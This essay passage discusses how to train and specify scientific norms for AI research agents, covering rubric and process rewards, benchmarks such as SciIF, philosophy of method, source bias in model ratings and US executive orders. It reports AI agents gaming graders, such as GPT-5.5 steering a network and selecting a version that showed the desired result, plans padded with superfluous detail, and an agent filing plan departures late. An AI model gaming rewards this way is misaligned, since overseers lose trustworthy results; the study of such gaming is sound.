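The reward was the average of the five scores. The grader had ten minutes to examine the agent's code and full log, and it could rerun the code. Faraday's instructions warn that fabricated results will score zero. For lesser faults, though, averaging lets an agent make up for a loss of 0.3 on integrity by gaining 0.1 on each of three other criteria.

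Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and on 60% of 68 new tasks, which came from papers that apply AI to other sciences. On the new tasks, its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. But on the training tasks, Faraday only roughly matched Claude on integrity, the criterion closest to the norm of traceability.

In one case where Faraday did much better, the task was to train a network to produce a regular rhythm. When the first attempt failed, Faraday's programmer began to set the network's weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5 on its own used starting values and extra training objectives to steer the network towards the rhythm, then selected a version that showed the right result. Such cases may not be typical, because Falck and colleagues chose them from those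 with the largest differences in score.

The same grader supplied the training reward and the final scores, which favours Faraday. The team therefore asked researchers with PhDs, or working towards them, to rank attempts without knowing which system had made them. The researchers put Faraday first among the three systems in 71% of 41 rankings. But the team used only attempts where the grader had already placed Faraday well ahead, so the result doesn't show that people prefer Faraday in general.

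Another test covered the ten tasks on which this grader and a simpler one disagreed most. The reported rank correlations imply that the grader and a human agreed on which of two attempts was better roughly 60% of the time, compared with about 65% for two humans. The grader therefore agreed with humans nearly as often as they agreed with each other, though neither rate is high.

### Rewards for single steps

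A rubric reward usually gives one score to a whole run. If the finished report is good, training makes every step behind it more likely, including careless ones. A process reward scores each step separately. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) trained a model to choose between solutions to math problems, using human ratings of about 800,000 solution steps. The model chose a correct solution for 78% of test problems, compared with 72% for a model trained only on whether final answers were right.

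Thais and colleagues want similar rewards for science because a correct prediction from flawed reasoning is not scientific knowledge. In the tutoring study, a grader could penalise the agent for choosing a model by its p-value even if the estimate turned out to be right. But scientific steps are harder to mark than mathematical ones. For instance, whether the agent should exclude pupils who missed a test depends on why they were absent. Thais and colleagues accept that marking such steps needs expert knowledge, and suggest that simulators or peer reviewers' comments might supply some of the marks.

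Falck and colleagues used a partial version of this idea, in which the grader divides the credit for a run among its steps. Suppose a run has two steps of equal length and scores 0.2 above the other attempts at the same task. If the grader gives the first step three times as much credit as the second, their training signals are 0.3 and 0.1. If a run scores below the others, none of its steps can get a positive signal, however careful they are. The method still helped, since training collapsed after about 50 updates when the team removed it.

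### Automatic checks and stated evidence

Once written, an automatic check needs no judgement. For the tutoring report, a program could reject the report if it omits any p-value in the log. It would give the same result every time, and good writing couldn't influence it. But it couldn't assess whether one p-value of 0.03 among twelve supports the conclusion.

*SciIF* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 334 university-level science problems, each with requirements such as stating assumptions or checking that a formula applies. Its grading combines automatic checks with two language models as judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and scores correctness and compliance separately. An answer complies only if it gives explicit evidence of meeting every requirement, and where the models judge, both must agree. The strongest models tested got more than 80% of the answers right, but the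 best compliance rate was 29.6%.

The team then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 910 other problems, first with examples and then with rewards for stating evidence.

| Stage | Compliance | Correct answers | General instructions (IFEval) | Science questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.1% | 24.3% | 80.4% | 63.3% |
| After learning from examples | 3.1% | 30.2% | 81.7% | 67.0% |
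| After rewards as well | 7.0% | 31.7% | 83.2% | Not reported |

Compliance more than tripled, but 93% of answers still failed. The last two columns show modest gains on tests that the training didn't target. Within the science questions, physics scores rose from 68% to 76%, but chemistry scores fell from 61% to 58%. Neither test involves doing research, so the study doesn't show whether the trained model would analyse the tutoring data more honestly.

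The judges credit only what an answer states, which makes their verdicts easy to audit. Su and colleagues note that one added sentence can turn a failure into a pass. The judges must fail an answer if a stated check is wrong, but a model could still learn to write "the formula applies at this temperature" out of habit, and would pass whenever the sentence happened to be true.

The wording of the judges' instructions also affected the scores. The first scores, 68.7% from GPT-5.1 and 88.0% from Gemini 3 Flash, differed partly because the judges tolerated different amounts of numerical error. After the team wrote error thresholds into the instructions, the scores were 79.1% and 81.4%. The judges may still have passed different answers despite the similar totals.

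### Gaming the measure

Systems built to write conference papers are an example of proxy gaming, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it was meant to track. Thais and colleagues cite the first version of The AI Scientist, which graded its papers with an automated reviewer modelled on conference review. Conference acceptance is a useful sign of quality when most authors are trying to discover something. But a system optimising for acceptance can also succeed by choosing an easy dataset and leaving out failed runs.

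Lists of limitations have the same problem. An agent can earn credit for writing that its sample was small even if it had the budget for a larger one, as the agents in the two open-ended research projects did. To prevent this, Claude wrote in its prompt for GPT-5.5 that disclosure "earns NO credit" towards the score for a faithful experiment. But an agent that gains nothing by admitting a shortcut has less reason to admit it. Some of the rubrics from Falck and colleagues instead give partial credit for a weak result if the agent describes it as weak.

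Goel and colleagues saw the training scores diverge from the plan quality they were meant to measure. The training grader's scores kept rising, but scores from a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, stopped rising after about 120 steps. The plans had begun to include superfluous details, which may have raised the weaker grader's scores without improving the plans. The team therefore used the version from step 100.

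### The human record

Scientists also follow norms in form but not in substance. Medical researchers often preregister a trial's outcomes and then report different ones. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their plans. On average, the trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and each added about five new outcomes without declaring them. The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials, but the journals published only 23 of the letters.

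Checklists have also had disappointing results. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial with 1,689 manuscripts on animal research submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE*. For about half of them, the journal requested a completed ARRIVE checklist, which covers details such as how researchers assigned animals to groups. None of the accepted papers in either group fully met the guidelines. Authors could complete the checklist without supplying every detail it listed, much as a model can mention evidence without using it.

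Developers have an advantage over journals because a scaffold can compare an agent's plan with its report before anyone reads it, and hold back the report until the agent declares every change from the plan. Goldacre and colleagues had to compare plans and papers by hand after publication.

### Countermeasures and their limits

Both teams that trained with rubrics hid them from the model so that it couldn't tailor its answers to them. This makes gaming harder but doesn't prevent it, because a model can still learn from its scores what the grader rewards. The plans written by Goel and colleagues' model still drifted towards superfluous detail.

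Developers can use a stronger grader that plays no part in training to decide when to stop training, as Goel and colleagues did with Claude 4 Sonnet. They acknowledge that developers of the most capable models have no stronger grader and would need human experts, who are slow and expensive.

Rerunning the code can expose invented numbers and results that depend on a lucky random start, but not selective analysis, because the tutoring regression will give a p-value of 0.03 every time anyone runs it on the same data.

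A new trial in a second district would be a much better test. If tutoring has no effect, the chance that the second trial also shows a significant benefit is only 2.5%. But the trial might take a school year, and reinforcement learning needs feedback on a huge number of attempts. Faraday's training took more than 50,000 (659 updates with 80 attempts each). In fields where trials are slow, developers can therefore use new trials to audit a few finished reports, but not to supply the training reward.

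Reproducing published results is faster, because the grader already has the original figure. But a reward for matching that figure could teach an agent to confirm whatever a paper claims. Falck and colleagues believe that results that don't replicate have caused them little trouble so far, because the papers in their collection are well regarded and highly cited. They accept that graders would have to recognise such results if the collection were larger, but their rubrics give credit to an agent that openly reports a mismatch.

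In one of their own tests, a language model rewrote ten papers to make a different claim, usually the opposite of the original. One rewritten paper claimed that a correction step in a common training method was unnecessary. The grader preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 on 19 of 20 invented tasks, which included these ten. If a rewritten claim was false, a high score could mean either that Faraday honestly reported the mismatch or that it found a way to make the claim look true.

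## Writing a specification when philosophers disagree

Prompts, rubrics and automatic checks can only enforce a norm that someone has already chosen, and philosophers disagree about many of the candidate norms. A developer doesn't have to settle every dispute. Some make no difference to what an agent should do, and some change its conclusion only when the evidence is closely balanced. A few are about whether anyone should give an agent fixed rules at all.

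### What a disagreement does to the instructions

Scientific realists think that well-supported theories are roughly true, even in what they imply about things nobody can observe. Anti-realists such as van Fraassen think scientists need only accept that such theories fit the observations. In *Philosophers on Philosophy: The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, David Bourget and David Chalmers report answers from 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. About 72% accepted or leaned towards realism, and 15% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. In *Scientific Realism in the Wild* (2020), James Beebe and Finnur Dellsén found that natural scientists held more realist views than social scientists or historians and philosophers of science.

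This split hardly affects what a research agent should do. Both camps would want it to collect the same data, disclose the same analyses and make the same forecasts about tutoring. They would disagree only about whether to call its best theory "probably true" or "adequate to the test scores".

Other disputes change the verdict in hard cases. These include whether a stopping rule affects the evidence, how much accuracy is worth giving up for simplicity, and how bad a wrong approval would be. Every camp would be impressed if the tutored pupil did better in all twelve pairs, but they would disagree about a result of nine out of twelve. The PhilPapers survey suggests most philosophers don't expect a single right answer in such cases. About 70% thought two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and about 19% denied it. Neither survey asked about p-values or stopping rules, so neither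 shows how philosophers divide on the questions a specification writer most needs to settle.

### Feyerabend's case against fixed rules

Paul Feyerabend argued in *Against Method* (1975) that any fixed rule of method would sometimes have held science back. His main example is Galileo's defence of Copernicus.

Opponents of Copernicus pointed out that a stone dropped from a tower lands at its foot. If the earth turned, they said, the tower would move hundreds of metres east during the fall and leave the stone behind. Galileo replied that the stone shares the earth's motion, and that observers see only motion they don't share. Feyerabend held that Galileo had little independent evidence for this new account of motion, and that he won readers over by presenting it as something they already knew.

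The telescope had a similar weakness. People could check its view of a distant building by walking there, but they couldn't check its view of the sky, and Galileo had no adequate theory of optics to explain why it should work for the sky. When he demonstrated it to scholars in Bologna in 1610, they couldn't see Jupiter's moons clearly. A scientist who followed the rule "drop a theory that conflicts with well-established observations" would have dropped Copernicus's theory. Feyerabend concluded that the only rule with no harmful exceptions is "anything goes". He later explained that he meant this as the only rule a believer in universal rules would have left after studying the history, not as a method he recommended.

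The argument counts against rewarding an agent for giving up a hypothesis whenever evidence contradicts it. But Feyerabend chose a case in which the rule-breaker turned out to be right. In 1903, the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new radiation, N-rays, and kept defending it after others failed to detect it, though N-rays don't exist. To decide whether agents should break a rule, a developer would need to know how often breaking it leads to a success like Galileo's rather than an error like Blondlot's. Galileo's case is also a much weaker argument against rules of disclosure. Feyerabend thought concealment helped Galileo's cause, but an agent can pursue an unpopular theory and still report everything that counts against it.

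### Rules that scientists test and revise

Larry Laudan agreed that no method is permanent, but he denied that this makes all methods equally good. In *Science and Values* (1984) and later papers, he treated a rule of method as a claim about means and ends, such as "if you want to know whether a drug works, compare treated patients with untreated ones". Evidence can count for or against such a claim. Medical researchers discovered that patients can improve because they expect to, so they began giving the comparison group a dummy pill. They then learned that a doctor's expectations also affect the results, so they stopped telling doctors which patients had the real drug.

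Laudan used the same idea against relativism, the view that we cannot choose rationally between rival standards. Kuhn had suggested that opponents in a scientific revolution may disagree about theories, methods and aims all at once. Laudan replied that these usually change at different times, so scientists can use the parts they still share to judge the part in dispute. He added that even if the evidence never singles out one theory, it can still rule out many.

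John Worrall objected in 1988 that if every principle of method can change, nobody has grounds for calling a change an improvement. Laudan started from a rule he thought all sides accept, that methods which have served an aim well in the past will probably continue to do so. Worrall could answer that this rule is itself a fixed principle. The difference matters little to a developer, who can test almost every clause in a specification under either view.

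Each clause needs a stated purpose so that it can be tested. The clause "Withhold the outcome data until the agent files a plan," for example, is hard to evaluate by itself. If its stated purpose is to reduce false findings, the developer can run agents with and without it on data that contain no real effect, and drop it if it makes no difference.

### Four ways to write around a dispute

A cautious developer could specify only the norms that every camp accepts, such as disclosing all the data and analyses. The five norms that Thais and colleagues propose are a more ambitious version of this shared core. But a minimal core gives no guidance in the close cases where the agent most needs it. The agent will still reach some conclusion in those cases, by following habits from its training that nobody chose.

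Rules can also vary by field. Thais and colleagues hold that norms such as verifiability are universal, but that each field has to define them for its own work. In chemistry or particle physics, a result is verifiable if another laboratory can repeat the experiment. Astronomers can't repeat a supernova, so they look for independent kinds of evidence that support the same conclusion, and an agent that required repetition in every field would reject most of their work.

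Leaving standards to each field is risky because a field may have bad habits. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten papers on making AI systems safe. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. One person did the coding, and with so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Still, an agent that learned its standards from this field would probably not learn to ask for independent checks. Navaie instead proposes a written code for the field, with stricter rules because its researchers have to show that a system will not do something dangerous. In interdisciplinary work, an agent could also choose whichever field's standard its result happens to meet. For example, economists, psychologists and education researchers all study tutoring.

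Helen Longino would write rules for the community rather than for reaching conclusions. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), she argues that a community's claims deserve trust when it meets four conditions. It has public forums for criticism, its members respond to that criticism, they share public standards for judging it, and they weigh arguments without deferring to rank or power. For research agents, this could mean that other agents and people criticise each report and its author must answer in writing.

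Longino's norms protect unwelcome criticism, but they work less well against critics who argue in bad faith. Tobacco companies spent decades raising doubts about the link between smoking and cancer, and a rule that every objection needs an answer would have helped them. Longino allows a community to take a critic's competence into account, but someone then has to judge that competence. AI agents also need critics who think differently, because a hundred copies of one model may all miss the same mistake.

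Finally, the agent can report its result under several standards. A reader of the study of twelve pairs would see a p-value, a likelihood ratio and perhaps a posterior probability. This is honest, but it lets readers choose a standard after seeing which one supports their view, much as the tutoring agent chose among twelve models. It also doesn't specify how to train the agent, because a training reward has to score some reports higher than others.

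### When the source changes the score

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) develops a procedural approach in more detail, starting from a problem Loi found in how language models rate arguments. Between December 2025 and January 2026, he ran 26 tests on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. In most of them, a model rated a short policy argument from 0 to 1, then rated the same text again when it was attributed to various politicians, think tanks and campaign groups.

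In one run, Claude gave a score of 0.65 to an argument for keeping Germany's limit on public debt, both when it had no author and when the author was Christian Lindner, a politician who favours low spending. It gave the argument only 0.60 when the author was Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, because the position seemed inconsistent with her party's. In another run, Claude raised its score from 0.65 to 0.75 when an argument for loosening the limit came from Lindner, reasoning that he must have had strong grounds to change his mind. So Claude lowered one score and raised another because the author was unexpected. It also defended opposite principles at the end of different conversations, saying in one that the author shouldn't matter and in another that readers should consider the source.

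These tests can't show what caused the changes, because the model usually saw its earlier ratings, which may have influenced the later ones. In Loi's log, Claude rated one argument about AI regulation seven times in a continuing conversation, and its scores varied by 0.25 in one run and 0.30 in another. The scores varied by only 0.03 in a run where the software removed the earlier answers each time. The prompts also differed in other ways, so this single run doesn't prove that the earlier answers caused the difference.

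Loi therefore preregistered a larger study, *The Argument and the Letterhead* (2026), in which each rating came from a separate request. It collected 2,976 usable ratings from five chat models and Jev, a system built to evaluate text. There were six arguments, two on each of three topics. Here are the average scores that one model, GPT-6 Sol, gave to two arguments about American AI policy:

| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group | Attributed to College Republicans |
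|---|---|---|
| AI is mainly a matter of national security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| AI is mainly a matter of civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

The gap between the two groups' scores is 0.28 for the first argument and 0.02 in the other direction for the second. The difference between these gaps, 0.30, measures how much the effect of the source depends on the argument. A general bias against CODEPINK would lower both of its scores by the same amount, and a better argument would score higher by the same amount under both names, so neither explains the result.

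The study treats differences above 0.05 as notable. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each exceeded this on at least one German and one Swiss comparison, while GPT-4o and Jev never did. Loi warns that a small difference doesn't prove a model ignores sources. The study collected no ratings without a named author, so it can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the score or the Republicans' name raised it. Loi favors the explanation that models react to whether an argument fits its supposed author, but the study didn't separate this from other possible causes, such as how familiar or expert the source seems. He also chose which written explanations to read closely after collecting the data.

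A source's name can also affect answers to factual questions. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tested whether a note could lead a language model to abandon a correct answer. Attributing the note to the session's organiser or a professor, instead of another participant, raised the error rate by about 10 percentage points, or by about 25 if the note included a false rationale. It made little difference which authority signed the note. The study tested only one model in one language.

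### Loi's two kinds of constitution

Most claims that AI systems read are testimony they can't check, so the source can be evidence. The obvious remedy, telling the model to ignore the source, would discard any such evidence. Loi calls this approach "Platonic" because it assumes that someone can certify in advance what correct reasoning is. He accepts it where a reader can inspect the claim directly, as with a mathematical proof.

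Suppose a tutoring company publishes a study that finds no benefit from its own programme. If the programme worked, the company would be very unlikely to publish such a result, so the study is better evidence against tutoring than the same report from a rival. Loi calls this a costly signal, because the company loses something by sending it. The inference fails if the company didn't write the study or loses nothing by publishing it, for example because it has already stopped selling the programme.

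A Platonic constitution could include a rule that gives extra credit to such testimony. Loi replies that the cost of speaking against one's own side varies with the person and the setting, so no list of rules could cover every case. He proposes a "Liberal" constitution, which tells the system how to reason about sources and leaves the conclusion open. Its basic test comes from the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A policy for forming beliefs is acceptable if nobody who wants a cooperative and self-correcting community of inquiry could reasonably reject it. Loi derives eight principles from this test:

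- **Transparency:** state the reasons and evidence, including any judgement about the source.
- **Costly signal crediting:** give testimony more weight when it cost the speaker something and the cost is a reason to trust it.
- **Challenge-responsiveness:** answer objections with reasons.
- **Revisability:** change a policy because of good reasons but not because of social pressure.
- **Calibration:** neither overstate confidence nor hedge more than the uncertainty requires.
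- **Provenance:** show whether a claim comes from training, inference, the conversation or an outside source.
- **Representation fairness:** describe contested positions in a way their holders would recognise.
- **Gaming resistance:** give the same judgement when only the framing changes.

Four "orientations" explain how to apply them to sources. The system should ask what position the speaker would normally take, based on public records rather than stereotypes, what the speaker stands to lose by departing from it, and what access the speaker has to the facts. The remaining orientation is the most useful for a specification. It requires the system to separate three questions: whether the argument is good, whether the source is credible, and whether the source really made the argument. GPT-6 Sol could reasonably doubt that CODEPINK wrote an argument for national security, but that doubt doesn't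 weaken the argument.

Loi doesn't test whether a model can follow the constitution, and he leaves open whether developers should use it in training or in a prompt. A developer could start by asking for three separate scores instead of one, then check whether the argument's score still changes with the name.

### Whether the procedure is neutral

Loi argues against the Platonic approach on the grounds that nobody knows what correct reasoning is in general. His own principles therefore shouldn't depend on one contested view of correct reasoning, but several do. Calibration requires assigning a degree of confidence to a claim, which likelihoodists refuse to do. Loi acknowledges that costly signal crediting is a claim about what counts as evidence. He answers that this principle is open to revision and depends on context, but a Bayesian could say the same of a prior.

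Other principles leave the difficult decision to whoever applies them. To resist gaming, a system has to identify which changes are only framing, and someone who thinks sources are irrelevant would count a change of the author's name as framing. To represent disagreement fairly, it has to identify which questions are still open. A company that disputes the evidence against its product would call the question open, while most researchers might say it was settled long ago.

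The test of reasonable rejection has a similar problem. It counts only reasonable objections from people who share the goal of cooperative, self-correcting inquiry. Most scientists would accept that goal, so the restriction does little harm in scientific work. It matters more when a general chatbot applies the same constitution to people who trust a religious text or a political leader above open criticism.

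Loi's principles could still be good ones, but these objections show that they need a defence that doesn't rely on neutrality. Laudan offers one. Researchers could use studies whose results others have since confirmed or overturned to test whether models that credit costly signals judge reports more accurately. If they do, a developer has a good reason to keep the principle, even if some philosophers could reasonably reject it.

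### Norms by executive order

A developer can also let an authority decide which norms to specify. The United States government tried to set such norms in 2025 with two executive orders, one on science and one on AI.

The science order, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025), requires federal science to be reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, collaborative, skeptical of its own assumptions, designed so that hypotheses can be falsified, subject to unbiased peer review, accepting of negative results, and free from conflicts of interest. Agencies must also publish the data and models behind influential findings, with some exceptions, and weigh each piece of evidence by its quality and relevance. Most scientists would agree with nearly all of these requirements, and many resemble the norms that Thais and colleagues want for AI.

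The agreement weakens once agencies define the words. *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025), the National Institutes of Health (NIH) plan for carrying out the order, calls a finding reproducible if independent researchers consistently reach it by several methods. The US National Academies used the word in 2019 to mean getting the same result from the same data and code. The U.S. Treasury's *Tenets of Gold Standard Science* lists "replicable" where the order has "reproducible". The tutoring report with one significant result out of twelve would pass the National Academies' test, because the code gives 0.03 every time, but it would probably fail the NIH's.

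The order also takes a position on how cautious to be. It directs agencies to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" only where the law requires them or they are otherwise pertinent. One of its examples is a fisheries agency that used a worst-case projection of the number of right whales to justify limits on lobster fishing, which a court overturned. Presenting a worst case as likely is a mistake on any view, but whether to plan for it depends on how bad it would be to lose the whales or the fishery. Under Navaie's code for AI safety, by contrast, researchers should concentrate on the worst case. Both rules are presented as standards of good science, but each contains a judgement about which error is worse.

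Supporters see the order as a remedy for a real problem. Marlo Lewis calls it a "sea-change in national policy" in *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, published by CEI, a free-market think tank. CEI also highlights the instruction to protect employees who hold dissenting scientific views, which is close to what Longino wants. The White House, in *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025), presents the order as a way to rebuild public trust.

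Critics dispute both the order's premises and its enforcement. FABBS, a federation of behavioural science societies, objects in *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025) that trust in scientists had fallen since the pandemic but had lately begun to recover. The campaign group Stand Up for Science organised an open letter against giving political appointees power over scientific findings. Under the order, a senior appointee, usually appointed by the president, runs the process for handling alleged violations and correcting scientific information. The appointee may consult scientists when setting up this process but doesn't have to. The objection to appointees' power is the most serious, because whoever enforces vague standards such as "skeptical" and "unbiased" decides what they mean.

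The AI order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), covers language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be "truth-seeking", meaning that they are truthful, prioritise scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's instructions and specification. If an agency ends the contract because the vendor broke these terms, the vendor pays the costs of removing the model.

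AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* as enacted on 23 July 2025. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance telling agencies what documents to request from vendors. Another order, in September 2026, told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", but they don't have to reissue earlier presidential actions, according to the National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology*. The science programme was still active in the summer of 2026. *Oh no, science to get the Trump "gold" treatment* (2026), a post on the blog Pharyngula, attacked a new release from the White House science office as an attempt to radically change how American science works.

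The White House, in *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), defends the executive order on AI as protection against models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. One example in the order is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in its images. Axios reported in *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) that the order advises the government to hesitate to regulate models in the private market. As a buyer, the government can reasonably set terms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that companies would bend their models towards the government's views to win contracts.

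The two principles can also conflict. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology and lists "unconscious bias" among its concepts. But researchers can study whether tutors unconsciously expect less of some pupils and whether this affects the pupils' scores. If the evidence showed such an effect, a truth-seeking agent would have to report it, and an official could then accuse its developer of building in ideology.

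An authority can end an argument by making a decision, but only until someone else takes office. The science order restored the scientific integrity policies of January 2021 and required agencies to revise or rescind, where necessary, those issued over the next four years. A specification that followed official policy would have changed with each administration, even if nobody had learned anything new about which methods work.

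### A clause on optional stopping

Rival camps may still be able to agree on what an agent should record and report. Here is a draft clause for the dispute over when an agent may stop collecting data:

> Before you open any outcome data, file a plan that states what you will measure, which hypotheses you will compare, when you will look at the results and what will make you stop. You may depart from the plan, but first record the change, your reason and what data you have seen so far. In the report, give all the data in the order you collected them, and explain why you stopped. Give the likelihood ratio for the hypotheses in the plan. Also give the false-alarm rate of the procedure you followed, allowing for what you would have done if the results had been different, or state that you cannot calculate it. Do not call a result "significant" or "supported" without naming the standard you used.

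An error statistician gets a procedure with a known error rate, or an admission that the rate is unknown. A likelihoodist gets the likelihood ratio, which a Bayesian can combine with a prior. Each also gets a number they consider irrelevant, but they don't have to use it. Feyerabend could accept the clause too, since it allows the agent to break its own plan.

Agents can already do much of this. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a research agent running on Claude models filed plans with stopping rules before nearly all of its studies and numbered its planned departures. In two of the science studies, however, it filed a departure too late, once at the same time as the materials it covered and once after two pilot readings it was meant to govern. A scaffold could prevent this by withholding further data until the agent has filed the change. An AI reviewer of the same studies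 was reliable when it recalculated numbers but unreliable when it interpreted them. A developer could therefore let a model check the arithmetic in the clause but should have a person read the reasons.

Suppose the agent planned to test twelve pairs of pupils and found the tutored pupil ahead in nine. It recorded a departure from its plan, tested twelve more pairs, and found the tutored pupil ahead in eight, for a total of 17 out of 24. The data are now 7.7 times as probable if the tutored pupil has a 75% chance of being ahead as if the chance is 50%. Someone who started with even odds would be 89% confident in the 75% hypothesis.

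The false-alarm rate depends on what the agent would have done next. Suppose it would have claimed an effect after either 12 or 24 pairs if the one-sided p-value was below 0.05, and would have stopped at 24 regardless of the result. Its chance of a false claim was then about 4.3%. This is below 5% even with two looks because the number of pairs is a whole number, which makes each look slightly stricter than the threshold requires. If the agent would have kept adding pairs until it got a significant result, it was certain to get one eventually. The data are the same in both cases, and the agent's account of its intentions may be wrong. The developer could give the first twelve results to fresh copies of the agent and count how often they continue, much as Gunsilius and colleagues did with the choice of analysis. This would provide only an estimate.

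The clause also doesn't specify which hypotheses to compare. If the agent had named a 60% chance in its plan instead of 75%, the likelihood ratio would be 4.7 instead of 7.7. The clause also doesn't specify which number to put in the headline, or which report a grader should reward if one agent stops at twelve pairs and another continues. Someone at the school district still has to decide whether 17 pairs out of 24 justifies paying for tutors.
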